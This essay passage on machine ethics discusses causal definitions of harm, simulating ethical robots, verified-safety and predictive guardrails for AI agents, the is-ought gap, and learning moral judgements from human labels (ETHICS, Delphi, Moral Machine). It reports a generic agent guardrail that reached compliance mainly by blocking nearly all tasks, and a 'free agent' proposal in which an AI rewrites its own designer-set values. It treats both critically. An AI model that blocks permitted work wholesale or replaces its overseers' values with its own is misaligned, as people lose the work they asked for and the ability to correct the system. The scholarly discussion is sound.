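Philosophers call this pre-emption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military case in which a drone bombs a refugee camp it has mistaken for a rebel camp, just before the rebels would have killed everyone there. They repair the definition with an account of causation that lets us hold some other facts as they actually were when we ask what would have happened without the assassin's poison. If we remove his poison but keep the fact that the backup didn't poison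 the drink, the victim lives, so his poison caused her death. Richens and colleagues have their own measure for such cases, which follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that they don't explain how to choose the paths.

Beckers and colleagues count an action as harming someone only if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than it could have been and also worse than a default level of well-being. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he could have been, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is not having any. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season for years, his default would be to get a new set, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping it. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing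 the default, and they consider it an advantage that people who disagree about euthanasia can express this as a disagreement about defaults.

The judgment also depends on which options the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its designers assume that the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the model includes only the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob, but the alternative would have been worse. Bob says that he could have swerved clear if the car had alerted him. If we add that option and accept his claim, the car left him worse off than alerting him would have, so the manufacturer has a reason to leave that option out of the model.

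### Robots that simulate before acting

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes the view that any plausible moral theory must give consequences at least some weight. Roboticists can estimate physical consequences by giving a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. In 2014, Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a robot of this kind, which simulated its possible actions twice a second, looking ten seconds ahead. They explain its decision rule with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

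| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous to the human. In this case, it moves forward and to the right, and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

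In the trials, a second small wheeled robot played the human and the hole was virtual. The first robot headed off the second in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In the remaining runs it saved neither. In one of these, described in the paper, it tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time, which Winfield (2014) calls dithering in *On internal models, part 2*. The successes also depended partly on chance, because small differences in the robots' starting positions and timing could make one "human" appear to be in danger first. The robot would probably have saved more of them by choosing one at random and sticking to that choice.

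Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two humanoid Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. They based their standard on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, obey them second and protect itself third. Two tables marked possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous.

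When the robot had no order and nobody was at risk, it gave up its initial goal, the dangerous table, and went to the safe one. When the "human" ordered it to the dangerous table, it obeyed. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it, even though this brought the robot closer to the danger too. In the last experiment, the robot had an order to go elsewhere, and it intercepted the "human" before carrying out the order.

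The experiments show that a physical robot can use simulation to follow the laws in order of priority, but they show this in a very simple world. The robot's model assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards whatever they are looking at, and stops when a robot comes within half a metre. The designers decided which table was dangerous and wrote the formula that combines safety and obedience into one score. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the result extremely fragile, because a small change to the code, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities. Winfield's 2014 team did not claim that their own robot was ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept.

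### When a small factual error changes the verdict

Both robots treat the simulated outcome of each action as certain. Suppose instead that a robot estimates the probability p that the person will fall into the hole if the robot stands still. If we use the danger scores above and count only the danger to the person, standing still has an expected danger of 10p, and bumping into her has a danger of 4.

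If p is 0.42, standing still scores 4.2 and the robot should intercept her. If p is 0.38, standing still scores 3.8 and the robot should leave her alone. An error of four percentage points, perhaps from misjudging her walking speed, reverses the ranking even though the moral part of the calculation stays the same. If p were 0.9, an error of the same size would not change the ranking, because the two options tie only at p = 0.4.

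When one outcome is far worse than the other, the two actions tie at a much lower probability. With the care robot's scores of −5 for a needless call and −100 for a missed vital dose, calling the doctor is the better choice if the chance that the drug is vital exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. The robot should therefore wait if it estimates the chance at 4% but call if it estimates 6%. Few people could confidently say which estimate was right.

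A defeasible rule such as "notify if the drug is vital" doesn't avoid this problem, because the robot still has to decide whether to treat the drug as vital. A designer who sets the cutoff at 50% probability accepts a large risk of a missed vital dose without writing it down. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system cannot handle uncertainty, and they list adding this ability as future work.

### Checking actions against a specification

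Some researchers want to make these calculations strict enough to act as a safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model represents how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification states a property the system should satisfy, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and any simplifications should be cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research goal and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

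*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) addresses the possibility that the world model is wrong. A system considers many theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities as data come in. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Suppose three equally plausible theories give 1%, 2% and 30%. Their average is 11%, so a system with a limit of 15% would allow the action. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is twice the limit. Bengio's more cautious rule uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, here 30%, so the system would block the action. The true risk cannot exceed this estimate as long as the true theory is among those considered. However, one far-fetched theory can make the system block a harmless action, so it matters a great deal how implausible a theory must be before the system drops it.

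Developers have begun to use looser versions of this idea to guard AI agents that operate computers. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model, to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In tests of long-term risks, the agent complied with policy in 100% of cases, up from 93.2% with no guardrail, and its task success rate rose from 22.7% to 35%. A generic defence also achieved full compliance, but the agent's success rate was 2.3%, so the defence seems to have worked mostly by preventing the agent from completing its tasks.

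Later results are more mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that giving predictions a larger role does not steadily improve safety. The benefit varies between models and environments, and the agent may complete fewer tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) adds that predicting the outcome of every action can take a lot of computation.

In all of these proposals, the definition of harm comes from outside the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a safety specification as a property that "we wish" a system to satisfy. In the experiments on predictive guardrails, the safety constraints are an input to the world model, alongside the context and the proposed action. Bengio's inequality limits the probability of whatever event the theories label as harm, whether or not the label is a good one. Developers can't simply copy a definition from the law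 either. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposed AI Act, and the European Commission reported that stakeholders wanted the word defined.

If the care robot's designers define harm as physical injury, a robot that hides refused pills in the man's porridge could satisfy the specification.

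## Whether moral conclusions can be inferred from facts alone

Suppose the care robot had a perfect world model. The model predicts that a pill hidden in the man's porridge will protect his heart, that he will never find out, and that he would be furious if he did. These predictions don't settle whether the robot may hide the pill. To settle that, the robot also needs a premise that isn't a prediction, such as "nobody may deceive a competent adult about his own treatment".

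Many philosophers think that moral conclusions cannot be inferred from any world model alone. They argue that a world model supplies only factual premises, and that a valid inference cannot introduce a kind of content its premises lack. On this view, a moral conclusion follows only if somebody has supplied a moral premise.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality start with what is the case, about God or human affairs, and then switch without notice to what ought to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that an "ought" could be deduced from an "is". The principle that moral conclusions cannot be deduced from facts alone is known as Hume's law, and philosophers call the separation between the two the is-ought gap.

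Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, discusses a believer who argues "God commands me to do X, so I ought to do X". The argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if God commands me to do X, then I ought to do X", but that premise is a moral principle. The argument would still need a premise of this kind if we replaced God's command with "most nurses approve of X" or "X produces the most well-being".

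The step easiest to challenge is the claim that premises "contain" their conclusions, which is a metaphor. Pigden notes that the claim is literally true of syllogisms, probably the only deductions Hume had in mind, because every term in a valid syllogism's conclusion also appears in its premises. Modern logic allows many other inferences.

### Prior's counterexample

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in *Logic and the Basis of Ethics* (1949), but offered counterexamples to it in a 1960 paper. The best known relies on the rule that any statement A entails "A or B", whatever B is. Let T be "tea-drinking is common in England" and N be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot".

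- Argument 1: T. Therefore, T ∨ N.
- Argument 2: ¬T, and T ∨ N. Therefore, N.

Both arguments are valid, so Hume's law fails whether or not the mixed sentence T ∨ N is a moral statement. If it is, argument 1 derives a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, argument 2 derives a conclusion that is certainly moral from only non-moral premises.

The moral half of T ∨ N does not affect whether argument 1 is valid. Pigden points out that we can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument stays valid, although nobody would say that we had learned something about hedgehogs from a premise about tea. He therefore restricts Hume's law to conclusions whose moral words we cannot replace in this way while keeping the argument valid. This restriction means he has to deny that deontic logic is really logic, because deontic logic treats "ought" as a logical word that helps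 to make arguments valid.

### Barrier theorems

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that Prior's trick also breaks principles that hardly anyone doubts, such as that statements about the past never entail statements about the future. For example, "It rained yesterday" entails "it rained yesterday or the sea will boil tomorrow". They looked for one repair for all these principles.

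They classify sentences by what happens when the moral standards change and the facts don't. A true descriptive sentence stays true through any such change. Whenever a normative sentence is true, some change to the standards, or some added possibility, would make it false. On these definitions T ∨ N is neither, because a change of standards can make it false if tea-drinking is rare but not if it is common. Prior's dilemma wrongly assumes that T ∨ N must be one or the other.

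Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected that the repaired law excludes too many sentences. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is logically equivalent to "either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", so it too counts as neither descriptive nor normative, and the law doesn't determine whether facts can entail it. Most of the rules a care robot needs, such as "if the patient is competent, accept his refusal", have this form.

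A later theorem by Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, covers these rules too. Each of her models has a set of possible worlds, one of which is actual, and a non-empty set S of "superb" worlds, where everything is as it ought to be. As in standard deontic logic, Op is true when p holds in every superb world. To shift a model, we pick a different S and keep everything else the same.

- A sentence is normative if at least one shift of one model turns it from true to false.
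- A set of premises is descriptive if no shift of any model turns it from true to false.

The theorem states that descriptive premises Γ entail a normative conclusion φ only if φ stays true under every shift of every model of Γ. To prove this, suppose some model of Γ has a shift that makes φ false. Because Γ is descriptive, it stays true after the shift. The shifted model therefore makes Γ true and φ false, so Γ does not entail φ.

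T ∨ N now counts as normative because, where tea-drinking is rare and New Zealanders ought to be shot, a shift can make N false, which makes T ∨ N false too. Argument 2 therefore has a moral premise, T ∨ N. Argument 1 falls under the exception, because T stays true under every shift and keeps T ∨ N true.

The exception also covers a more useful inference, which the philosopher George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "the robot cannot reach the man" entails "it is not the case that the robot ought to reach him". An AI system can thus use its world model to rule out an obligation without a moral premise.

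However, facts alone cannot determine which of two possible actions the robot ought to take. Suppose the facts allow the robot either to wait or to notify the doctor. Without changing any fact, we can shift S so that it contains only worlds where the robot notifies the doctor, which makes "the robot ought to wait" false. We can likewise make "the robot ought to notify" false by limiting S to worlds where it waits, so the facts entail neither verdict.

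Pigden (2025), in his review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, explains that Hume's law does not support the view, which some people draw from it, that moral claims are not factual or are neither true nor false. He points out that a closely related proof shows we cannot deduce the future from the past, and nobody concludes from it that claims about the future have no truth value.

### Goodness and water

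Ethical naturalism is the view that moral terms refer to natural properties, the kind that science can study. If goodness is the property of producing well-being, then a world model that tracks well-being also tracks goodness, even if no one has labelled it.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore tried to rule out inferring moral conclusions from facts alone, using what is now called the open question argument. Suppose someone says that "good" means "produces well-being". We can then ask, "This produces well-being, but is it good?" If the two expressions had the same meaning, the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But a person who understands every word can still wonder about the answer. Moore thought the same was true of any other natural property, and concluded that goodness is a simple, non-natural property.

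The usual reply to Moore's argument compares goodness with water. Before modern chemistry, people understood the word "water" and could still wonder whether water consisted of hydrogen and oxygen. The question was open, and the answer turned out to be yes. Two expressions can therefore differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Moore's argument shows at most that "good" and "produces well-being" differ in meaning. Pigden wrote in a 1989 paper that Moore could infer a difference in properties from this only by relying on a "naive and dubious Platonism".

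I think this reply succeeds against Moore, but it doesn't establish that goodness is well-being, or anything else in particular.

 

Chemists could test whether water is H2O by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen and recombining them. The evidence that goodness is well-being consists mostly of moral judgements about cases, so anyone who thinks it wrong to trick the man into taking his pill will count that case against the claim.

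A reasoning program also cannot use an identity that nobody has given it. It cannot derive "the glass contains water" from "the glass contains H2O" until someone adds that water is H2O. Pigden holds that a statement identifying goodness with a natural property would itself be a moral premise, so a naturalist can accept Hume's law. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy* (2017) argues, by contrast, that naturalism entails the most extreme entanglement of the natural with the normative.

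The two seem to use different notions of entailment. If goodness is well-being, then no situation could have one without the other, just as no glass could contain H2O without containing water. But the inferences from well-being to goodness and from H2O to water are not valid by their logical form, and a theorem prover can make only inferences that are valid in this way.

### Inference without proof

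Hume's law limits deduction, but people learn most of what they know in other ways. Past sunrises don't entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they make it reasonable to expect that it will. Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on opinion. *in defense of the gap* suggests that Hume's law leaves them with abduction, or inferring the hypothesis that best explains the data.

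Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, gives a reason to take arguments from facts to moral conclusions seriously. Nobody could hear all the evidence that the earth is round and then just ask why he should believe it, because we would want to know how he answered the evidence. Foot doubted that anyone could dismiss a moral argument this way either, though R. M. Hare had described someone who did.

A machine could also reason abductively, by looking for the principle that best fits people's judgements about many cases. If it accepts the judgement "hiding the pill is wrong" as a premise, it is not reasoning from facts alone, because that is already a moral claim. It could start instead from the fact that most people say hiding the pill is wrong, but this supports a moral conclusion only if people's judgements tend to be right, and there is little besides other moral judgements to check them against.

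### Free agents

One AI researcher has proposed a "free agent", a machine that would revise its own values by reasoning. The researcher argues that even a robot that flawlessly obeys "do not harm any human" still relies on its designer's understanding of good and bad. The proposal describes the machine's main parts but includes no working code.

The world model is a map of world states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. An evaluation assigns each state a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial evaluation. The agent can also perform "mental actions", which load, compare and change information in an internal workspace. It learns from experience which sequences of these actions are useful. Some sequences end by changing the evaluation, so the agent's reasoning affects which states it pursues as well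 as how it reaches them.

A toy robot shows how this might work. Its programmers give it a rule that if it ever sees yellow, it will believe that yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief has no effect, because separate rules control the robot's actions. Then a monitoring mechanism detects that the robot's choices conflict with its beliefs about value and overwrites the action rules. The robot now picks yellow shoes instead of red ones. In a free agent, learned reasoning would replace the rule about yellow.

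That rule takes the robot from "is" to "ought" by connecting a fact, that the robot has seen something yellow, to a belief about what matters. Learned reasoning would also need something to connect facts to beliefs about what matters, and the proposal does not specify what. The researcher suggests simply assuming that the agent will form beliefs about value that change its evaluation, and admits that this assumes the moral motivation a critic would say is missing.

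One critic argued that the initial evaluation is central, and that the proposal plays it down because it assumes agents will converge on similar values wherever they start. The researcher replied that he expects some convergence, but that experiments would have to show how much.

The care robot example suggests why the critic may be right. Two free agents could start with different values, one with the man's health and the other with his consent. Both discover that he swallows pills when they are hidden and that he would object. The first agent raises its score for hiding pills and the second lowers it, though both have reasoned consistently from the same facts. Reasoning could bring them closer if each also gave some weight to what the other valued, but that convergence would depend partly on their initial evaluations.

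Another critic asked what would count as evidence about morality. If moral truths are independent of culture, an agent's upbringing can only introduce errors, but if they depend on culture, its upbringing is informative. An agent that doesn't know which is true doesn't know how to learn from what it sees. The critic also noted that the model assigns value to states rather than actions, which favours consequentialism.

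The researcher answered that the model was only indicative, and that an agent could come to represent actions as what matters. Some basic claims might hold in every culture, such as that less pain for everyone is better than more, while others might vary. He also accepted that an agent without access to moral truth might have to rely on human intuitions as the best guide available. That is sensible, but it means the free agent would partly learn its values from people.

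A third objection was that the design only replaces the problem of finding a safe set of values with that of finding a safe process for learning them. The researcher accepted that one could describe the whole process as maximising a single fixed function, but considered it more useful to think of the values as changing.

The hope for convergence rests on the claim that human values have moved towards equality, dignity and less violence, and that this was no accident. The first critic replied that people call any change in their values "progress", so in a world of growing oppression they might celebrate growing loyalty to family and nation. The researcher countered that many ethicists in that world would probably object, and that some trends, such as the trend in steel production, cannot pass for moral improvement. Even if he is right about history, machines might not converge on the same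 values, because they may lack the biology and capacity for empathy that humans share.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in 2012, holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any goal. The thesis is about which goals are possible and doesn't imply that they are all equally likely. The researcher behind free agents accepts it in this form but denies that an agent's values are arbitrary, arguing that a robot with a human-like brain, human-like feelings and a normal schooling would not end up caring only about cuddling elephants.

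The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a generally intelligent agent would use its understanding of the world to decide whether its goals were valid. If he is right, nobody could build a general intelligence with a fixed goal, which is a strong claim to make before general intelligence exists.

Orthogonality is separate from Hume's is-ought gap because it concerns what an agent pursues, not which conclusions follow from which premises. A con artist may know exactly which of his actions are wrong and still commit them. Likewise, a machine could give correct moral verdicts while pursuing an unrelated goal, so orthogonality doesn't prevent it from telling right from wrong.

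### Do learned values take an "is" for an "ought"?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that Hume's law still applies to a system that learns values, even though no programmer has to write its moral premises. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist and misogynistic remarks. The fact that people behave in racist ways does not imply that they ought to, so a system that takes its norms from observed behaviour infers an "ought" from an "is". Kim et al. call this error the naturalistic fallacy.

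The logical point is correct, but Tay failed because the users it learned from set a bad example. If it had learned only from unusually kind people, inferring how one ought to behave from how they behaved would have been just as invalid, but Microsoft would have had no reason to shut it down.

Training also does not deduce moral conclusions from facts. A system's prediction that "most nurses would call this wrong" is a factual claim, which may be accurate. Someone must decide to treat it as a moral verdict, and that decision rests on a premise such as "experienced nurses are usually right about refused medicine". Kim and colleagues accept that a premise like "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would connect facts to moral conclusions, but reply that we can then ask what facts justify it. We can ask the same about any moral principle, including one that a programmer writes into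 a theorem prover. The premise about nurses is also much more modest than the one about machines, and easier to defend.

Kim and colleagues' objection is stronger against learning from behaviour than against learning from judgements. Suppose nurses often hide pills in food but say, when asked, that this is wrong. A robot that copies what they do will hide pills. If it learns from what they say, its input includes a moral claim, "hiding pills is wrong". Kim and colleagues themselves distinguish the normative "lying is unethical" from the descriptive "many people find deception to be unethical". A label in a training set can be read either way. If we read it as the nurse's moral claim, the system has moral premises, and the remaining worry is whether they are true.

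Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs, and studies that found professional ethicists' intuitions as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. They conclude that designers need independently defensible principles to evaluate the training data, because checking the data against principles learned from it would be circular. They grant that a system can learn from the bottom up without committing the fallacy of inferring moral conclusions from facts alone, if ethical principles validate what it learns. They propose a hybrid in which learning supplies only facts.

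The charge of circularity is harder to answer than the charge of fallacy, but it also applies to principles. Kim and colleagues do not try to defend the particular principles they chose, and philosophers commonly test such principles against judgements about cases. If a principle implied that the robot should deceive every patient, most people would reject it. Principles and judgements can each be used to correct the other, so a learned system isn't uniquely circular, though it does need some means of correction besides agreement with its examples.

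## Learning moral scores from human judgements

The most direct way to learn moral verdicts from people is supervised classification. Researchers collect descriptions of actions, ask people to label each one, and train a neural network to predict the labels. The network converts a description such as "hiding a pill in a patient's porridge" into a list of numbers and computes a probability for each possible label. If people labelled the action "wrong" and the network gave that label the probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.51 when p is 0.6 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty, which makes the human labels more probable. The trained network can then classify actions that nobody has labelled.

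This probability reflects how widely people agree that an action is wrong, not how wrong it is. Almost everyone would call it wrong to steal a colleague's pen, while people disagree about assisted dying. A well-trained classifier would therefore give "wrong" a higher probability for stealing the pen, although people who oppose assisted dying consider it far worse than petty theft. Comparisons between actions are a better basis for ranking them.

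### Fitting scores to comparisons

Suppose researchers show people many pairs of actions and ask which is better. The standard model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each action a score u. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring a to b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. We can also run the formula backwards to get a gap from a choice rate:

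u(a) − u(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Say 100 nurses compare each pair of the care robot's options. Suppose 75 prefer reminding to waiting, and 75 prefer waiting to notifying the doctor. The score gap in each case is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Only gaps matter, so we can set the score for notifying to 0, which puts waiting at 1.10 and reminding at 2.20. The scores then predict that 90 nurses will prefer reminding to notifying, because a gap of 2.20 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

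If only 80 do, no set of scores fits all three rates exactly. Training then finds the scores that make the nurses' actual choices most probable. In this model, those are the scores at which each action's predicted number of wins equals its real number. Waiting won 25 + 75 = 100 of its 200 comparisons, or half, so its score lies midway between the other two. Reminding won 75 + 80 = 155. Trial and error shows that a gap of 0.86 between neighbouring scores gives reminding about 70 + 85 = 155 predicted wins, so the scores are 0, 0.86 and 1.72.

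The procedure also works when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 70 nurses prefer reminding to waiting, 70 prefer waiting to notifying, and 60 prefer notifying to reminding. Reminding now has 110 wins, waiting 100 and notifying 90, which gives gaps of about 0.13.

| Remind over wait | Wait over notify | Remind over notify | Fitted scores (notify, wait, remind) | Predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
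| 75% | 75% | 90% | 0, 1.10, 2.20 | 75%, 75%, 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 0, 0.86, 1.72 | 70%, 70%, 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 0, 0.13, 0.27 | 53%, 53%, 57% |

In the last row, the scores put reminding above notifying and predict that 57 nurses would agree, when 60 of them chose the opposite.

Any system that assigns each action a single number will produce a transitive ranking, because numbers cannot form a cycle. A transitive ranking is therefore not evidence that the judgements behind it were transitive. The nurses' combined judgements may form a cycle even if each nurse is consistent. Somebody who sees only the scores 0, 0.13 and 0.27 cannot tell whether the nurses were nearly indifferent or had clear preferences that formed a cycle.

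### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, used both methods on the language models of the time. Their ETHICS dataset has over 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers removed scenarios with low agreement. The longer common-sense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether a poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

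For the well-being task, workers ranked about 23,000 pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Eating a sour apple, for example, ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. The researchers trained networks to output a score U(s) for each scenario s, using the penalty −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the more pleasant scenario in the pair and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network in place of a list of scores, and the network can score scenarios that nobody has compared.

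The best network ordered 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On a harder test set, filtered to remove superficial clues, it got 67.4% right. In the common-sense task, a different network's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 63.4%, and one of the smaller networks' fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. This kind of filtering tends to keep examples that models get wrong, so some drop was inevitable, but drops this large suggest that the networks had relied heavily on wording.

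Some of the learned scores were absurd, even though they form a transitive ranking. One network scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, $101,000 at 14.9 and $101,101 at 11.5. It scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty cup at −1.7. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident.

A score of this kind measures how pleasant a situation is for one person, so even an accurate score would not be a moral ranking. If the man never discovers the pill in his porridge, his breakfast may be just as pleasant as before. A utilitarian could build a moral ranking by adding up such scores for everyone affected, but the designer has to supply the moral principle that the scores should be added.

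### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tried moral classification on a much larger scale with Delphi. They started with a language model of 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights) already trained on common-sense questions, since many moral judgements depend on knowing how the world works. They then trained it on 1.7 million labelled examples from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. That total overstates how much moral judgement went in, because the researchers expanded the largest source, 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations, by turning statements into questions, adding context and reversing verdicts.

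Delphi can adjust its verdict to context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. In a test with 259 situations of varying complexity, adding context always moved its verdicts in the same direction as people's, although the size of the change matched less often.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 60.2% for the older GPT-3. They take this as a sign that general training does not fully equip language models to predict human moral judgement. But Delphi had trained on examples from the same source, while GPT-4 had not seen any. GPT-3 improved to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples in its prompt, so much of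 its original shortfall probably came from not knowing how the crowdworkers used the labels.

The public found many errors within days of Delphi's release. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents "okay" but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also struggled with illegal acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

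The researchers looked for social bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The disagreement rate was highest for groups defined by social class or wealth, at about 6%. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have made some of the errors by treating the original wording as a claim about how the world is, though under the new wording it still disagreed more often with statements about a few groups, including homeless people.

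Jiang and colleagues then chose about 78,000 questions that the public had asked, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. A version trained on these corrections disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of the reworded ones. So learning from judgements can correct some of the errors it causes. But to count the errors, the researchers had to assume that everyone should have all the declared rights, which they did not learn from the crowdworkers.

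### Prediction or prescription?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues criticised Delphi a month after its release. They developed the criticism further in a conference paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), arguing that any model for generating moral judgements from text is unsafe, however accurate it is.

Some objections to Delphi concern the data. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy is "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but not really a moral judgement. Short descriptions also leave out facts that matter, and many are ambiguous. For example, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one.

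Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to treating the average moral judgement as the correct one. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess can come close to the truth, and weighing the ox can confirm it. No measurement can confirm a moral judgement, and they point out that in some parts of Europe the majority is hostile to Roma people. They add that societies correct such prejudices through debate and dissent, whereas a model trained on today's judgements reproduces the status quo, and nobody can argue with it or hold it accountable.

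Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is strictly descriptive. They base the method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find the principles behind ordinary moral judgements by collecting judgements about many cases. In the 2025 article, they argue that this approach leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing rules would. They also defend the broad range of labels, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions.

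Talat and colleagues reject the first part of this reply because they think a sentence such as "it's wrong" prescribes something whatever Delphi's makers intended. They have a point about the output, but Jiang and colleagues could have fixed it by having Delphi report that "most US crowdworkers would call this wrong". How people use the predictions matters more. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to select the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, and other researchers used it to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful actions. In both cases, people chose to treat the prediction as a verdict by letting it determine what a system did.

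The two sides are closer on averaging people's judgements than they seem. Jiang and colleagues concede that crowdworkers share prejudices, and cite Rawls's later view that principles of justice and ordinary judgements should correct each other. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. The two sides still disagree about whether to build such systems at all. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that assist human decisions and have safety built in, like seat belts in a car, but no model of ethics. That works for many machines, but the care robot would still need some way to choose between reminding the man and calling his doctor.

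### Combining the votes of 1.3 million people

Delphi's training merges everyone's judgements into one model from the start. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, instead built a separate model for each person. They used about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail.

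Each outcome is a list of numbers x that describes who would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The model of voter i multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so the score is u(x) = βᵢ · x. It then converts the difference between two outcomes' scores into the probability that the voter picks one over the other, using a curve based on the normal distribution that closely resembles the logistic function. The researchers fitted the weights to each person's choices, averaged them over all voters, and had the system choose the outcome with the highest average score.

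They proved that, given the averaged model, this outcome would also be a winner under most common voting rules. To measure how much averaging distorted the vote, they compared the averaged model's choices with an estimate of how the individual models would have voted. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures don't show that the system agreed with the voters, because the individual models may be wrong. Each voter had supplied only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation, models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100.

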